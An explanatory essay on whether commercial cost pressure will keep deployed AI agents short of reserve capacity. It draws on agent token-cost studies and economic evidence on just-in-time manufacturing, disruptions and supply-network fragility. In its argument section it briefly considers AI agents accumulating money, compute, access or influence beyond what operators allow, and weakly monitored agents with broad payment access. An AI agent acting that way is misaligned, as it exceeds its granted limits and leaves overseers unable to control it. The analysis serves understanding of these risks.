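# Will commercial cost pressure keep deployed AI agents fragile and short of reserve capacity?

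## What would make an AI agent lean, and why might cost pressure do it?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. The model is the trained program that produces the text and chooses the next step. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists three parts of an agent: a model, tools such as connections to other software, and guardrails, which are rules limiting what the agent may do. Definitions differ mostly in how much supervision they assume. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight", but many commercial agents pass difficult cases to a person.

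Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research, and they pay each time an agent runs, so they have a reason to economise. Manufacturers had a similar reason when they adopted lean methods, above all just-in-time production, which means ordering small amounts often to keep little stock. An agent is lean in the same sense if it runs with as little reserve capacity as normal conditions allow. Reserve capacity, or slack, means resources beyond what normal operation needs, such as idle computing power, spare budget, a second supplier or extra checking.

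### What a run consists of, and who pays for it

A retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests, one of the example uses in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order in a database, checks the claim against the refund policy, and either sends the money or passes the request to an employee. Most of these steps take a separate round, in which the model reads everything so far and produces an action, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the record. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed eight models through this loop as they fixed software bugs. Each new round included the full, unchanged history.

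The main computing cost of an agent in use is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Providers charge for it by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The model re-reads the history in each round, so the token count grows faster than the number of rounds. If the opening prompt has *c* tokens and every round adds *a* more, the model reads *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds. With an opening prompt of 3,000 tokens and 500 added per round, it reads 20,000 tokens over five rounds and 52,500 over ten.

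Checks use a lot of input because they come late, when the history the model must re-read is longest. *TokenCast* (2026) traces an agent that answered a question about a long document in six calls to the model. Each call read about 130,000 tokens, and input made up 99.7% of the 787,465 tokens used. The agent had written its answer to the file by the third call. Preparing and checking the output afterwards took another 395,353 tokens, half of the total. Those tokens cost less than their number suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI charge roughly a tenth as much for re-read text as for fresh text, according to *Agentic-imodels* (2026). At that discount, the last three calls would have cost about 30% as much as the first reading of the document. Bai and colleagues found that input dominated the cost of their agents even with the discount.

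The model provider pays the fixed cost of training and the computing cost of each call, and recovers both through its prices. The deployer, here the retailer, pays the provider for tokens and its own staff for review. As Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, some firms are both provider and deployer. The customer with the broken kettle pays nothing directly, but has to wait and may be wrongly refused. Where customers buy the agent itself, Shahidi and colleagues expect a mix of subscriptions, per-token fees and free versions with advertising.

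Deployers' costs are also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task could differ up to thirtyfold in the tokens they used, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The user pays even if the task fails. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. A manager in that position will look for ways to cap spending.

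### Four kinds of reserve

There are four places to look. A deployer can save on the effort an agent puts into a task, on the resources it can draw on, on redundancy, and on human review. For the refund agent the savings would look roughly like this:

| Reserve | When the retailer keeps it | When the retailer cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort within a task | The model reasons at length about an odd claim, retries a failed lookup and checks the amount before paying | Brief reasoning, one attempt, no check |
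| Resources | Computing capacity and budget to spare for the rush after a holiday; permission to consult the courier's records too | Capacity and budget sized to an ordinary week; access to the order database only |
| Redundancy | A tested model from another provider can take over | One model from one provider, with instructions tuned to it alone |
| Human review | Staff approve large refunds, sample the small ones and have hours free for a bad day | Staff see a case only after a customer complains |

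Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model spends thinking before it acts, is often a setting. Some of that computation is wasted. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Cutting such loops would not remove useful reserve capacity. But useless retries cost the same as useful ones, so the deployer can't tell them apart from the invoice.

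Redundancy is the easiest reserve to overlook because the quality of the work doesn't visibly suffer without it. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of regulated financial firms, Shelby (2026) describes a system that is accurate, fair, documented and overseen, but depends on a single outside provider and has no rehearsed way to carry on without it. That system would meet the usual rules on trustworthy AI. Shelby attributes the gap partly to how firms are organised, because the people who assess models and the people who plan for disruption rarely keep a common register.

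Human review is likely to be the most tempting thing to cut. In the model that Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. On that model, review takes a growing share of the bill as agents improve. Review may also be slow to restore, because people used to become competent reviewers by doing the junior work that agents take over. Using a second AI to check the agent is cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same errors as the agent, in which case the retailer has less reserve capacity than it thinks. OpenAI advises sending high-risk decisions such as large refunds to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

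### Robustness, resilience and the average

Reserve can serve two purposes, robustness and resilience. Robustness means continuing to work correctly when inputs or conditions are unusual or hostile, and resilience means recovering quickly after a failure. A refund agent that spots a forged receipt is robust in that respect. An agent is resilient if it goes down with its provider but is working again on another model ten minutes later. An agent can have either property without the other. For example, a refund agent that catches every forgery may be useless for a whole day when its only provider has an outage.

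The literature uses "robustness" and "resilience" more loosely. Shahidi and colleagues use "robustness" to mean resistance to manipulation, which is one part of it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats resilience as more than recovery and includes the people around an agent as part of it. It warns that systems that remove those people for efficiency may drift from their purpose, and adds that discussions of security often overlook the resources that resilience requires.

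Neither property protects against failures that nobody notices. Shelby calls the main case silent degradation. A lender's scoring model starts receiving a new kind of applicant and becomes steadily less accurate, but it still returns scores on time and every measure of availability looks normal. The refund agent could degrade in the same way if its provider changed the underlying model and the agent began approving claims it used to flag. Recovery can't start until someone notices the failure, and in these cases the reviewers are the people who might notice it.

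Average performance hides most of this. Suppose two refund agents each handle 10,000 requests a day and get 98% right on ordinary days. One day in a thousand brings a shock, meaning a sudden change outside normal variation, such as an outage, a price jump, a surge in demand or the withdrawal of a model. On that day the lean agent gets 40% right and the other gets 90% right, so the lean agent makes 6,000 mistakes and the other makes 1,000. Over the thousand days, however, the lean agent averages 97.94% and the other 97.99%. These figures are invented, but any comparison based on averages will hide rare failures in the same way, and a buyer who sees only the averages has almost no reason to pay more for the second agent.

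### The argument and its sources

Several writers have made parts of the argument that cost pressure will make agents lean, but none has made all of it. Its general form is older than commercial AI agents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the security technologist Schneier (2020) wrote in *The Security Value of Inefficiency* that efficiency is profitable, that pursuing it produces systems that work in normal times and break under stress, and that the market will not supply the missing redundancy and overcapacity without regulation. Vardi (2022), in lecture slides, used just-in-time manufacturing as an example of gaining efficiency by giving up resilience. *Efficiency vs. Resilience* extends the criticism to computer science, where the analysis of algorithms has concentrated on time and storage, though it acknowledges that builders of computing systems have worked on fault tolerance for decades.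 Catalini and colleagues add the part of the argument about competition between firms that deploy agents.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Reserve costs money every day.
2. Its benefit shows only in rare shocks.
3. Competition rewards the deployer with the lower costs.
4. So deployed agents will be lean.

If this is right, lean agents will fail badly under shocks, and they will also lack the means to accumulate power, that is, to gain money, computing power, access or influence beyond what their task and their operators allow.

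Premise 1, that reserve costs money every day, is true of human reviewers and extra model calls, but less true of a second provider that charges only for use. Apart from some engineering and regular testing, such a provider costs close to nothing until the retailer needs it, unlike a warehouse full of parts. Some cuts also fail to save money. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what it had lost. The relevant evidence is therefore the measured cost of each safeguard in a working agent.

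Premise 2, that the benefit shows only in rare shocks, fits spare capacity and redundancy well but fits checks and human review poorly, because these also catch everyday errors. How far rare benefits lead firms to hold too little is an old question about inventory, and both the record of lean manufacturers and mathematical inventory models bear on it.

The premise about competition is the most disputed. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms still face pressure to deploy when verification is hard, and that releasing unverified systems becomes "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gain while others bear much of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard economic reason, which is that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties. By contrast, *When Does Regulation by Insurance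 Work?* (2025) holds that fierce competition should induce considerable investment in safety for many types of accident, but also that the leading AI developers neglect research on catastrophic risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the erosion of safety margins as something to establish case by case, since liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all change the outcome.

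These positions concern different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. A retailer whose agent pays out on thousands of forged receipts loses its own money and will act quickly. If the agent wrongly refuses customers who then give up, those customers bear the loss, which may never appear in the retailer's accounts. Premise 3 should therefore hold best for harms that nobody traces back to the deployer. The number of such harms depends on liability rules, contracts and insurance.

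The prediction that deployed agents will be lean (4) can be tested by checking how many deployers keep a fallback model, what reasoning effort they choose, and how much of the output a person reads. The answer may differ across the four reserves. For example, a firm could pay generously for reasoning, which improves the product every day, and still rely on a single provider.

Automated trading offers at least one precedent for the conclusion about shocks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion within 15 minutes. Research they cite found that automated market makers, programs that stand ready to buy and sell, had less capacity to bear risk than traditional ones and could not absorb the wave of selling. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, so the case shows what thin reserves can do in a fast market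 but is little guide to how often it will happen. Hadfield and Koh also expect copies of one agent to make the same mistakes at the same time. A single deployer's reserve is a weak defence against such correlated failure if every firm falls back on the same second provider.

The conclusion about power comes from separate work. Eric Drexler's talk *Reframing superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018) described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources", which makes limits part of the job. Margot Stakenborg has since examined the economic conditions under which a dangerous autonomous agent could run at all. The argument's weak point is that cutting costs doesn't limit everything that gives an agent power. A tight budget restricts computing time because it costs money, but permissions cost almost nothing to grant and take staff time to restrict. So the cheapest refund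 agent may well be one with broad access to the payment system and nobody reading its logs.

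## What did lean production gain manufacturers, and what did it cost them in a disruption?

Manufacturers were cutting reserve decades before anyone deployed an AI agent. Many American firms adopted just-in-time production from the early 1980s, and economists have since compared lean firms with others in ordinary years and in disasters. Their results bear on the argument's first two premises, that reserve costs money every day and that it helps only in rare shocks.

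### The cost of an order

Just-in-time production began at Toyota with a system called kanban, Japanese for "signboard" or "card". A card travels with each box of parts. When workers use up the box, the card goes back to whoever makes the part as an order for another box. Nobody makes a part until someone further down the line has used one, so manufacturers also call this a pull system. The method spread far beyond carmaking. Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, cites two industry surveys, from 2007 and 2015, in which about 70% of manufacturers had adopted lean manufacturing.

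Lean production saves money through cheaper orders as well as smaller stocks. Suppose a factory uses 100 brackets a day. Each delivery costs $500 in paperwork, haulage and unloading, whatever its size, and each bracket in the stockroom costs 10 cents a day. If the factory orders every *T* days, it holds 50*T* brackets on average and pays 500/*T* + 5*T* dollars a day. The cost is lowest at *T* = 10, when the factory holds an average of 500 brackets and pays $100 a day. If a long-term contract with a nearby supplier whose van calls regularly cuts the cost of a delivery to $20, the factory does best to order every two days, holding an average of 100 brackets and paying $20 a day. Ordering every two days while deliveries still cost $500 would have raised the bill to $260 a day.

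The leaner factory is also more vulnerable to disruption. If the supplier shuts for five days at a random moment, the factory that orders every ten days stands idle for 1.25 days on average, and the one that orders every two days stands idle for four. The leaner factory therefore saves $80 on every ordinary day but loses an average of nearly three more days of production in each such shutdown. The figures are invented, but real firms face the same trade-off, and they must first spend money to become lean. Ortiz lists the costs of rearranging the shop floor, negotiating long contracts and buying systems to share information with suppliers.

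### What adopters gained

No register shows which firms use just-in-time production, so Ortiz, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, extended earlier researchers' lists of adopters. Ortiz searched news reports and company filings for phrases such as "pull system" and "zero inventory", then read the documents to check whether and when the firm itself had adopted the method. The extended list has about 185 adopters, including Ford, Boeing and Dell, in a sample of about 2,500 listed US manufacturers from 1971 to 2019. The adopters' inventories begin to fall in the recorded year of adoption, so the dates look about right. Firms that adopted the method without announcing it count as non-adopters.

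Ortiz compared each firm before and after it adopted lean production, controlling for what happened in its sector each year. After adoption, the ratio of inventory to sales was about 13% lower, sales were 9% higher and sales per worker were 7.5% higher. Adopters' sales growth also varied about 17% less than that of other firms in the same sector, and their employment growth 23% less. These volatility figures come from a weaker comparison, with other firms rather than with the adopters' own past. They also depend on the method. An earlier version of the study, Ortiz (2022), in *Spread Too Thin*, put both reductions at about 7%.

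Ortiz acknowledges that the adoption results are not causal. Firms choose whether to go lean, and if more productive firms are more likely to do so, part of the 9% reflects how productive those firms already were. Isaksson and Seifert (2014), in *Inventory Leanness and the Financial Performance of the Firm*, studied 4,324 listed US manufacturers from 1980 to 2008 and found a nonlinear relationship between leanness and financial performance, so the same cut in stock is worth more at some stock levels than at others.

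### Where adopters were exposed

To measure supply trouble in general, Ortiz used official figures on unfilled orders, which pile up when factories can't deliver. They also pile up when demand is strong, so Ortiz divided them by new orders. When this ratio rises by 10%, sales fall by about 1.6% at firms that haven't adopted lean production, and by a further 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points at firms that have, depending on the controls. That makes lean firms 30 to 50% more sensitive. The 2022 version of Ortiz's paper found a similar pattern over the business cycle, with sales and employment at lean firms following the growth of the whole economy 25 to 30% more closely.

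Weather allows a cleaner test because firms don't cause it. Ortiz matched local weather events to suppliers' headquarters, then compared customers of the same supplier in the same year. When bad weather hit the supplier, sales fell 8.6% more at customers that had adopted just-in-time production than at those that had not, and employment fell 6.6% more. The comparison covers only 172 firms, and the employment result is statistically weak. With looser controls and 349 firms, the extra losses shrink to 2.5% and 1.4% and could be due to chance. However, a supplier's factories may be far from its headquarters, and Ortiz expects the resulting error to make the estimates too low.

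Ortiz also repeated the tests with a different definition of lean, which covered any firm whose inventory ratio had dropped below its industry's median for 1970 to 1974. The greater sensitivity to backlogs remained. The extra loss of sales in bad weather was 6.5%, but the loss of employment was no longer statistically significant. The sensitivity to backlogs is the best supported of these results.

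So the same firms were steadier in most years but more exposed in bad ones. Small, frequent orders let a firm match its purchases to its sales, which smooths out ordinary swings, but they leave it little stock to draw on when deliveries stop. A manager who judged risk by the usual year-to-year variation would conclude that lean production was safer.

The size of the two effects helps explain why a firm would accept the exposure. If we take both estimates at face value, an adopter that sells 9% more than before and then loses 8.6% to a storm at its supplier ends the year about where it would have been without adopting, and it is ahead in every year without a storm. This is rough arithmetic, since the estimates come from different samples and some of the 9% reflects which firms chose to adopt rather than the effect of adopting. It also counts only the adopter's own sales, not what its customers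 lose when it can't deliver.

### An earthquake and a lockdown

Losses of that second kind can be large, as they were after the earthquake off north-east Japan in March 2011. The earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident did most of their damage in four prefectures that produce 4.6% of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used the disaster to trace how a shock spreads from firm to firm. They used a credit-reporting agency's records of the suppliers and customers of roughly half of all Japanese firms. They compared sales growth in the following year at firms with direct or indirect links to the disaster area and at firms further away in the trading network.

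Growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower at firms with a customer there. It was also 2.8 points lower at firms whose suppliers had bought from the area and 2.1 points lower at firms whose customers had sold to it. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 points, compared with the loss of about 0.1 points expected from the region's size alone. The economy had been growing by 0.6% a year. In their model, the loss would have been 0.21 points if firms inside and outside the area had not traded with each other.

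Carvalho and colleagues grouped firms by their distance from the disaster, not by how much stock they held, so their results can't show that leaner firms did worse. They do show that a stoppage affects firms that never dealt with the damaged factory. A parts maker that keeps enough in reserve to continue delivering protects its customers and their customers, most of whom pay nothing for that protection. *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains*, a simulation with settings drawn from the same earthquake, assumes that firms aim to hold nine days of inputs on average. That covers a late delivery or a short closure, but not a month-long shutdown at a supplier.

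France in early 2020 is a better case for direct evidence on stocks. China closed factories one to two months before the pandemic slowed production elsewhere, and *Supply shocks in supply chains* (Martin, Lafrogne-Joussier and Mejean, 2021) treats that interval as a natural experiment. The study uses customs records for some 33,000 French firms that imported inputs and exported part of their output. It makes month-by-month comparisons between firms that had been buying inputs from China and those that bought only from other countries.

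Between February and April, imports fell 7% more at the firms exposed to China than at the comparison firms. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, the published paper (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022), reports that from February to June the exposed firms' domestic sales fell 5.5% and their exports 5%, relative to the comparison firms. In the earlier version by Martin and colleagues, the difference peaked in April, at 12% for domestic sales and 15% for exports, and had closed by June. Exporters temporarily stopped serving some of their foreign markets and did not raise their prices. The true losses were probably larger, because the comparison firms may have bought parts that contained Chinese inputs.

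Martin and colleagues then used balance sheets to measure how much stock the exposed firms had held before the shock. Firms with larger stocks did better, and their exports showed no statistically significant fall relative to the comparison group. This is the closest the manufacturing evidence comes to a direct test of whether reserves help, but firms choose how much stock to hold, and those that hold more may also be better prepared in other ways.

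Having suppliers in several countries before the shock made no detectable difference. Exposed firms without such suppliers found new ones afterward, so those that had diversified in advance gained little. The value of a second supplier depends on how quickly a buyer could otherwise find and start using a new one. An existing contract was worth little to a French manufacturer that could find another source of parts within weeks, but it might have been worth a great deal if testing and approving the new parts would have taken a year. The value of a second model provider to a company that runs agents also depends on how quickly the company could switch without one already in place.

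The stocks were enough partly because this shock was short. By 2021, after 18 months of the pandemic, inventories in French manufacturing were historically low, and Martin and colleagues accept that such buffers can't cover a crisis of that length. Stocks give a firm time, which is useful only if supply resumes or the firm finds a substitute before they run out.

### Thin stocks or long supply chains?

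Lean practitioners reject the idea that low inventories made supply chains fragile. The fullest reply is the Lean Enterprise Institute's *It's Time to See JIT as A Hero Rather than A Villain* (2021), in which Ken Eakin responds to newspapers that had blamed just-in-time production for shortages of masks, computer chips and many other goods. Eakin points out that the ratio of inventory to sales at US businesses had been rising since 2010 and was back at its 2000 level, so stocks were not low. Much of the stock was now at sea, as container shipping had grown along with overseas manufacturing.

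On this view, distance and complexity caused the shortages. A product that passes through a chain of ports, ships, trains and depots, each run by a different company, is likely to be delayed somewhere, especially when demand is high. Toyota's version of just-in-time production favours nearby suppliers, so a factory that keeps two days of parts from a supplier on the other side of the world has copied only part of the method. Eakin proposes shortening the chain, because a firm that counted the full cost of long and unreliable deliveries, not just the price per piece, would often find it worthwhile to produce nearer to its customers.

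Eakin is right that distance matters, but the world's total stock is a poor measure of reserve. Goods in a container at sea count as inventory, but a factory can't use them until they land, and in a disruption they are often the goods that are late. The French evidence also counts against the stronger claim that thin stocks don't matter. Every exposed firm in that study had a long supply chain because it bought from China, and those with more stock still did better. Some operations specialists take a middle position. In a white paper from ASCM (2023), an association of supply-chain professionals, Suzanne de Treville, who co-edits the *Journal of Operations Management*, says that resilience often requires some spare capacity or safety stock, and that lean is one strategy among several.

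Even people who think lean production is good for resilience agree with its critics that private firms are unlikely to pay for reserves against rare disasters. The Lean Enterprise Institute article quotes Jim Womack, one of the best-known advocates of lean methods, who wrote in 2006 that firms would go bankrupt if they tried to keep enough finished goods for a true emergency. He wanted governments to hold emergency stocks of the most vital supplies as a form of social insurance.

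### The trade-off for a whole economy

An economy's loss differs from the sum of its firms' losses because prices change and firms compete for the same materials. In some earlier models, including a well-known one by Khan and Thomas from 2007, inventories made almost no difference to booms and recessions. Khan and Thomas studied ordinary ups and downs. Ortiz built a similar model in which firms choose whether to adopt just-in-time production, and used it to study a large, unexpected supply disruption.

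In each period, a firm in the model decides whether to pay for just-in-time production, learns what an order would cost, decides whether to order, and then decides how much to produce. Adopters face lower order costs on average, so they order often and store little. A firm that has run out of materials and finds ordering too expensive produces nothing in that period. Ortiz chose the settings so that the simulated firms resembled the real ones in their sales and inventories, and then applied a shock that reduced output by as much as it fell in the United States in 2020.

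The 2022 and 2023 versions of the study give very different answers:

| | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lean economy based on data from | 1980–2018 | 1990–2019 |
| Comparison economy | One in which no firm can adopt just-in-time production | One based on data from 1971–1989, when the method was new in the US |
| Shock | Materials become harder to produce, so every unit costs more | Placing an order becomes more expensive and less predictable |
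| Gain in normal times | Firm value up 1.3%, welfare up 1.4% | Profits up 8.8%, welfare up 0.4% |
| Initial fall in output, lean economy | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Initial fall in output, comparison economy | 3.0% | About 0.5% |
| Output lost because of leanness | About 15% more | More than twice as much over the whole recovery |

The gains are hard to compare directly because firm value and profit are different quantities. Both versions include the welfare gain, or how much better off households are. It is smaller in the second, as expected when the comparison economy already contains some just-in-time firms.

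The losses differ mainly because the shocks differ. Higher material prices hurt every firm, lean or not. In a column also called *Spread too thin*, Ortiz attributes the modest extra damage in the 2022 version to more lean firms running out of stock and the rest producing less as they ration what they have left. A jump in the cost of placing an order does more harm, because lean firms depend on ordering cheaply and often. In the 2023 model, firms with low stocks cut back their orders when that cost rises, while firms with high stocks become more likely to order. When Ortiz raised both costs together, the first-year difference between the two economies shrank from 1.7 percentage points to about one.

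The change of comparison makes the 2023 result harder to interpret. Order costs differed between the two periods for reasons unrelated to lean management, such as the shift of freight from rail to lorries, and the model attributes some of those differences to the lean economy. The model also fits the earlier period less well, and greatly overstates how much sales varied among firms that had not adopted lean management. The direction of the result is more secure than its size, because the lean economy contracted further in both versions and under all the alternative settings Ortiz tried in 2023. How much further depends on whether the shock hits something lean firms rely on.

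Lean production deepens the contraction, but in the 2022 version it still left households better off after a shock as large as the pandemic. Ortiz calculates that productivity among producers of materials would have had to fall by almost 14%, about ten times the estimated drop, before an economy without just-in-time production came out ahead. This conclusion would change if such shocks were frequent enough, or if firms adopted lean production for reasons other than lower costs, such as pressure from investors.

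Firms in the model also prepare little for a shock they know may come. When Ortiz assumed they knew in advance of a 10% chance of the disruption, they raised their inventories by only about 1%. Storage is expensive, and the worst a firm can suffer is earning nothing for a time, which is one of several reasons private choices may leave too little reserve.

### Did firms rebuild their stocks?

If firms learned from disruptions, their inventories should rise afterwards and stay high, but the long-run figures are mixed. According to Ortiz, the average ratio of inventories to sales in the US economy outside farming was 23% lower in 1990–2019 than in 1971–1989. But Horwich (2022), in *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)*, reports that US inventories declined until the mid-2000s and then rose in nearly every industry from about 2004, long before the pandemic.

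Horwich describes work by the economist Maria Jose Carreras Valle, who traces much of the rise in inventories to imports from China. A ship takes about 30 days to reach the United States, so an importer needs enough stock to cover a month of changes in its own sales. In 2019, about three-quarters of ships from Asia arrived off schedule. In Carreras Valle's model, cheaper Chinese goods and better transport and information technology together explain 61% of the earlier fall in inventories and 34% of the later rise. Firms added reserve stock when delays became routine, but not enough for a pandemic, because insuring against the worst case would be "incredibly costly", Carreras Valle told Horwich.

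Some manufacturers increased their inventories after the pandemic hit them. Zhang and Doan (2024), in *Global Sourcing and Firm Inventory During the Pandemic*, tracked Japanese manufacturers from 2015 to mid-2021 using a quarterly government survey with about 6,000 observations per quarter. Importers already held more stock than firms that bought only at home, and from the start of 2020 they raised their inventories by a further 5.3% of quarterly sales relative to those firms. The increase was larger among firms that relied heavily on imports and among multinationals whose supplies from China had been disrupted. Zhang and Doan also cite a press report that stocks of car parts in Japan, the home of just-in-time production, were 30% higher at the end of 2021 than two years earlier.

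Not all of the importers' increase was deliberate reserve. Nearly half of it was finished goods, which also pile up when customers stop buying. Materials and half-finished products, which protect a factory against missing deliveries, account for 2.6 of the 5.3 points. Official Japanese figures show that the ratio of finished stock to shipments was still high in mid-2022, after production had recovered, but by then the Shanghai lockdown and the war in Ukraine had caused new disruption. In *From just-in-time to just-in-case*, Zhang and Doan call it premature to conclude that manufacturers have completely given up just-in-time production.

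Surveys since then suggest that many firms want to go back to holding less stock. The consultancy McKinsey surveys supply-chain managers each year, and its *Supply chains* reports that the share of companies relying on bigger inventory buffers fell from 59% to 34%. In the 2024 survey of 88 managers, described in McKinsey's *Supply chain inventory inertia*, 46% planned to reduce or drop their buffers, which would bring stocks to pre-pandemic levels or lower. Another 47% planned to keep stocks as they were, and only 7% planned to raise them. These samples are small, and firms may not carry out their plans. However, McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025), based on 100 companies, found that firms had been slowly reducing their buffers for three years, and that many named pressure on cash flow as a main reason.

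New tariffs interrupted that decline in 2025. Among affected companies, 45% told McKinsey they were increasing inventories, and some imported goods before the tariffs took effect. Few saw larger inventories as a lasting solution. The 2018 tariffs had the opposite effect. Paraskevas, Wiedmer and Craighead (2025), in *An Examination of the Tariff‐Induced “Tug of War” Between Inventory Buffering*, compared US firms in industries that imported the taxed goods with firms in other industries, and found that the affected firms became leaner.

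These findings are compatible. Before a tariff takes effect, an importer saves money by stocking up. Afterwards, each imported part costs more to buy and to keep in stock, which gives the importer a reason to hold fewer. If that explains the result for 2018, a shock leads firms to hold more in reserve only when it makes them fear running out, and one that only raises their costs can lead them to hold less. A jump in the price of model calls and an outage at the provider could therefore have opposite effects on how much reserve capacity a deployer of AI agents keeps.

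Firms may also replace some of their reserve stock with cash. Zhang and Doan cite research by Xiaodan Gao that links just-in-time production with larger cash holdings at US manufacturers. If adopters keep some of the money they save on stock as cash, a measure based on inventories alone makes them look more fragile than they are. Cash is also more flexible than stock, because it can pay wages during a stoppage, hire a cargo plane or help secure a new supplier, as many French firms had to do in 2020. But it helps only while someone still has parts to sell, and in a general shortage other lean firms are bidding for the same parts.

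## When does a firm hold too little reserve, and do AI agents fit the case?

Lean manufacturers lose more than others when supplies stop, but they may still hold enough stock, because extra stock might have cost more than the losses it would have prevented. To judge whether a firm's reserve is too small, economists compare it with the reserve the firm would hold if it paid for all the harm that a shortage causes.

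### How much spare capacity pays for itself

Suppose a company decides each morning how much computing capacity to rent for its agents that day. Demand averages 100 units and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so it falls between 80 and 120 on about two days in three. Each idle unit wastes $1, and each missing unit costs $9 in work not done.

The company should add units until the next one would waste as much as it saves on average. That unit saves $9 on days when demand is high enough to use it and wastes $1 on all other days. If *Cu* is the cost of a missing unit and *Co* the cost of an idle one, the savings and waste balance when the chance of having enough units equals *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*), which here is 9/10. The company should therefore rent about 126 units, 26 more than it needs on an average day, and it will run short on one day in ten. Economists call this the newsvendor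 rule because a newspaper seller faces the same choice every morning. Francis Edgeworth studied an early version in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

The rule justifies little reserve against rare shocks. If the company needs a unit only one day in a thousand, the unit pays for itself only if going without it on that day costs at least $999. If going without it costs only $9, even an owner who counted everyone's losses would not keep it, so holding little reserve is not in itself a mistake.

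### When customers bear the loss

Now suppose that customers bear two thirds of the loss from a shortage, because they wait or go without and the company pays them nothing. Each missing unit still causes a $9 loss, but the company bears only $3 of it. By the same rule, the company covers only 75% of days and holds about 13 spare units instead of 26. The average shortage triples, from about one unit a day to three. The smaller reserve saves the company $4 a day and costs its customers another $12 a day.

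The reserve is too small because of this gap between private and social cost. If the company had to compensate its customers in full, it would go back to 26 spare units. An outsider can't detect the gap by counting spare units, because another company with 13 might lose only $3 for each missing unit and harm nobody else, in which case 13 would be the right number.

### A supply network at the edge

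Many customers are companies with customers of their own, so a loss that nobody compensates can pass through many of them. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) analyzes what happens when every firm in a network protects only itself.

In their model, a firm makes a complex product from several essential inputs, each tailored to its needs. Rolls-Royce, for example, designed the Trent 900 engine for the Airbus A380. The firm has several possible suppliers for each input, and its link to any of them may fail, perhaps through a late shipment or a misunderstood order. The firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce. Those suppliers depend on their own suppliers in the same way, and so on back to firms that use only standard goods.

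Let *x* be the chance that a link works, *r* the share of suppliers able to produce, *n* the number of possible suppliers for each input and *m* the number of inputs. A given supplier delivers with probability *xr*, and all *n* suppliers of an input fail together with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ. The firm needs all *m* inputs, so the share of firms able to produce at the next stage is

(1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ.

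To find the share for a longer chain, start with *r* = 1 and apply the formula once for each stage. With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, it gives these shares of working firms:

| Chance that a link works | After 3 stages | After 10 stages | In a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 82% | 42% | 0% |

In a very long supply chain, production collapses if links work less than about 84.4% of the time. Just above that threshold, each stage loses a little less than the one before, and the share of firms that can produce levels off at 79%. Just below it, the losses continue from stage to stage until no firm can produce.

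The collapse happens only if firms need more than one tailored input. If each firm needed just one such input, with two possible suppliers, the share of working firms would fall smoothly, reaching zero when links worked half the time. The collapse also requires firms to depend on suppliers they chose in advance. If they could order from any supplier already known to be working, 92% of firms would still produce when links worked 80% of the time, however long the chain.

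Stoppages spread through real firms that need several parts at once. Elliott and colleagues cite two 1998 strikes at General Motors parts plants, which led another 100 parts plants and then 26 assembly plants to shut down. The estimated cost was $2.83 billion in earnings. It is much harder to establish whether any real network is near a threshold. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota reportedly traced its suppliers to the tenth level and identified 400,000 items, but still had not finished mapping the network.

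### Why firms would settle there

Firms in the model can pay to make their links more reliable, for instance by visiting a supplier's plant or looking for another supplier. How much they pay depends on the network's productivity, which Elliott and colleagues treat as the value of firms' output relative to the cost of good links. If productivity is low, nobody invests and the network produces almost nothing. If it is high, firms keep their links safely above the threshold. For a range of values in between, firms invest just enough to keep their links at the threshold.

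This happens because each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. If every link were strong, nearly all firms would produce, and competition would push down profits. Each firm could also safely spend less on its links, because it needs only one working supplier for each input. Spending would fall until enough suppliers were failing that firms gained by investing in their links again, which happens at the edge of collapse. The network withstands ordinary accidents, which affect only some links. But if tighter credit or congested ports make every link slightly less reliable, production collapses.

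Elliott and colleagues prove that this outcome is inefficient. Near the threshold, slightly more spending by everyone would prevent an enormous loss, so a planner acting for the whole network would always spend more. A single firm receives only a small part of that benefit, because much of it goes to the firm's customers, their customers and consumers.

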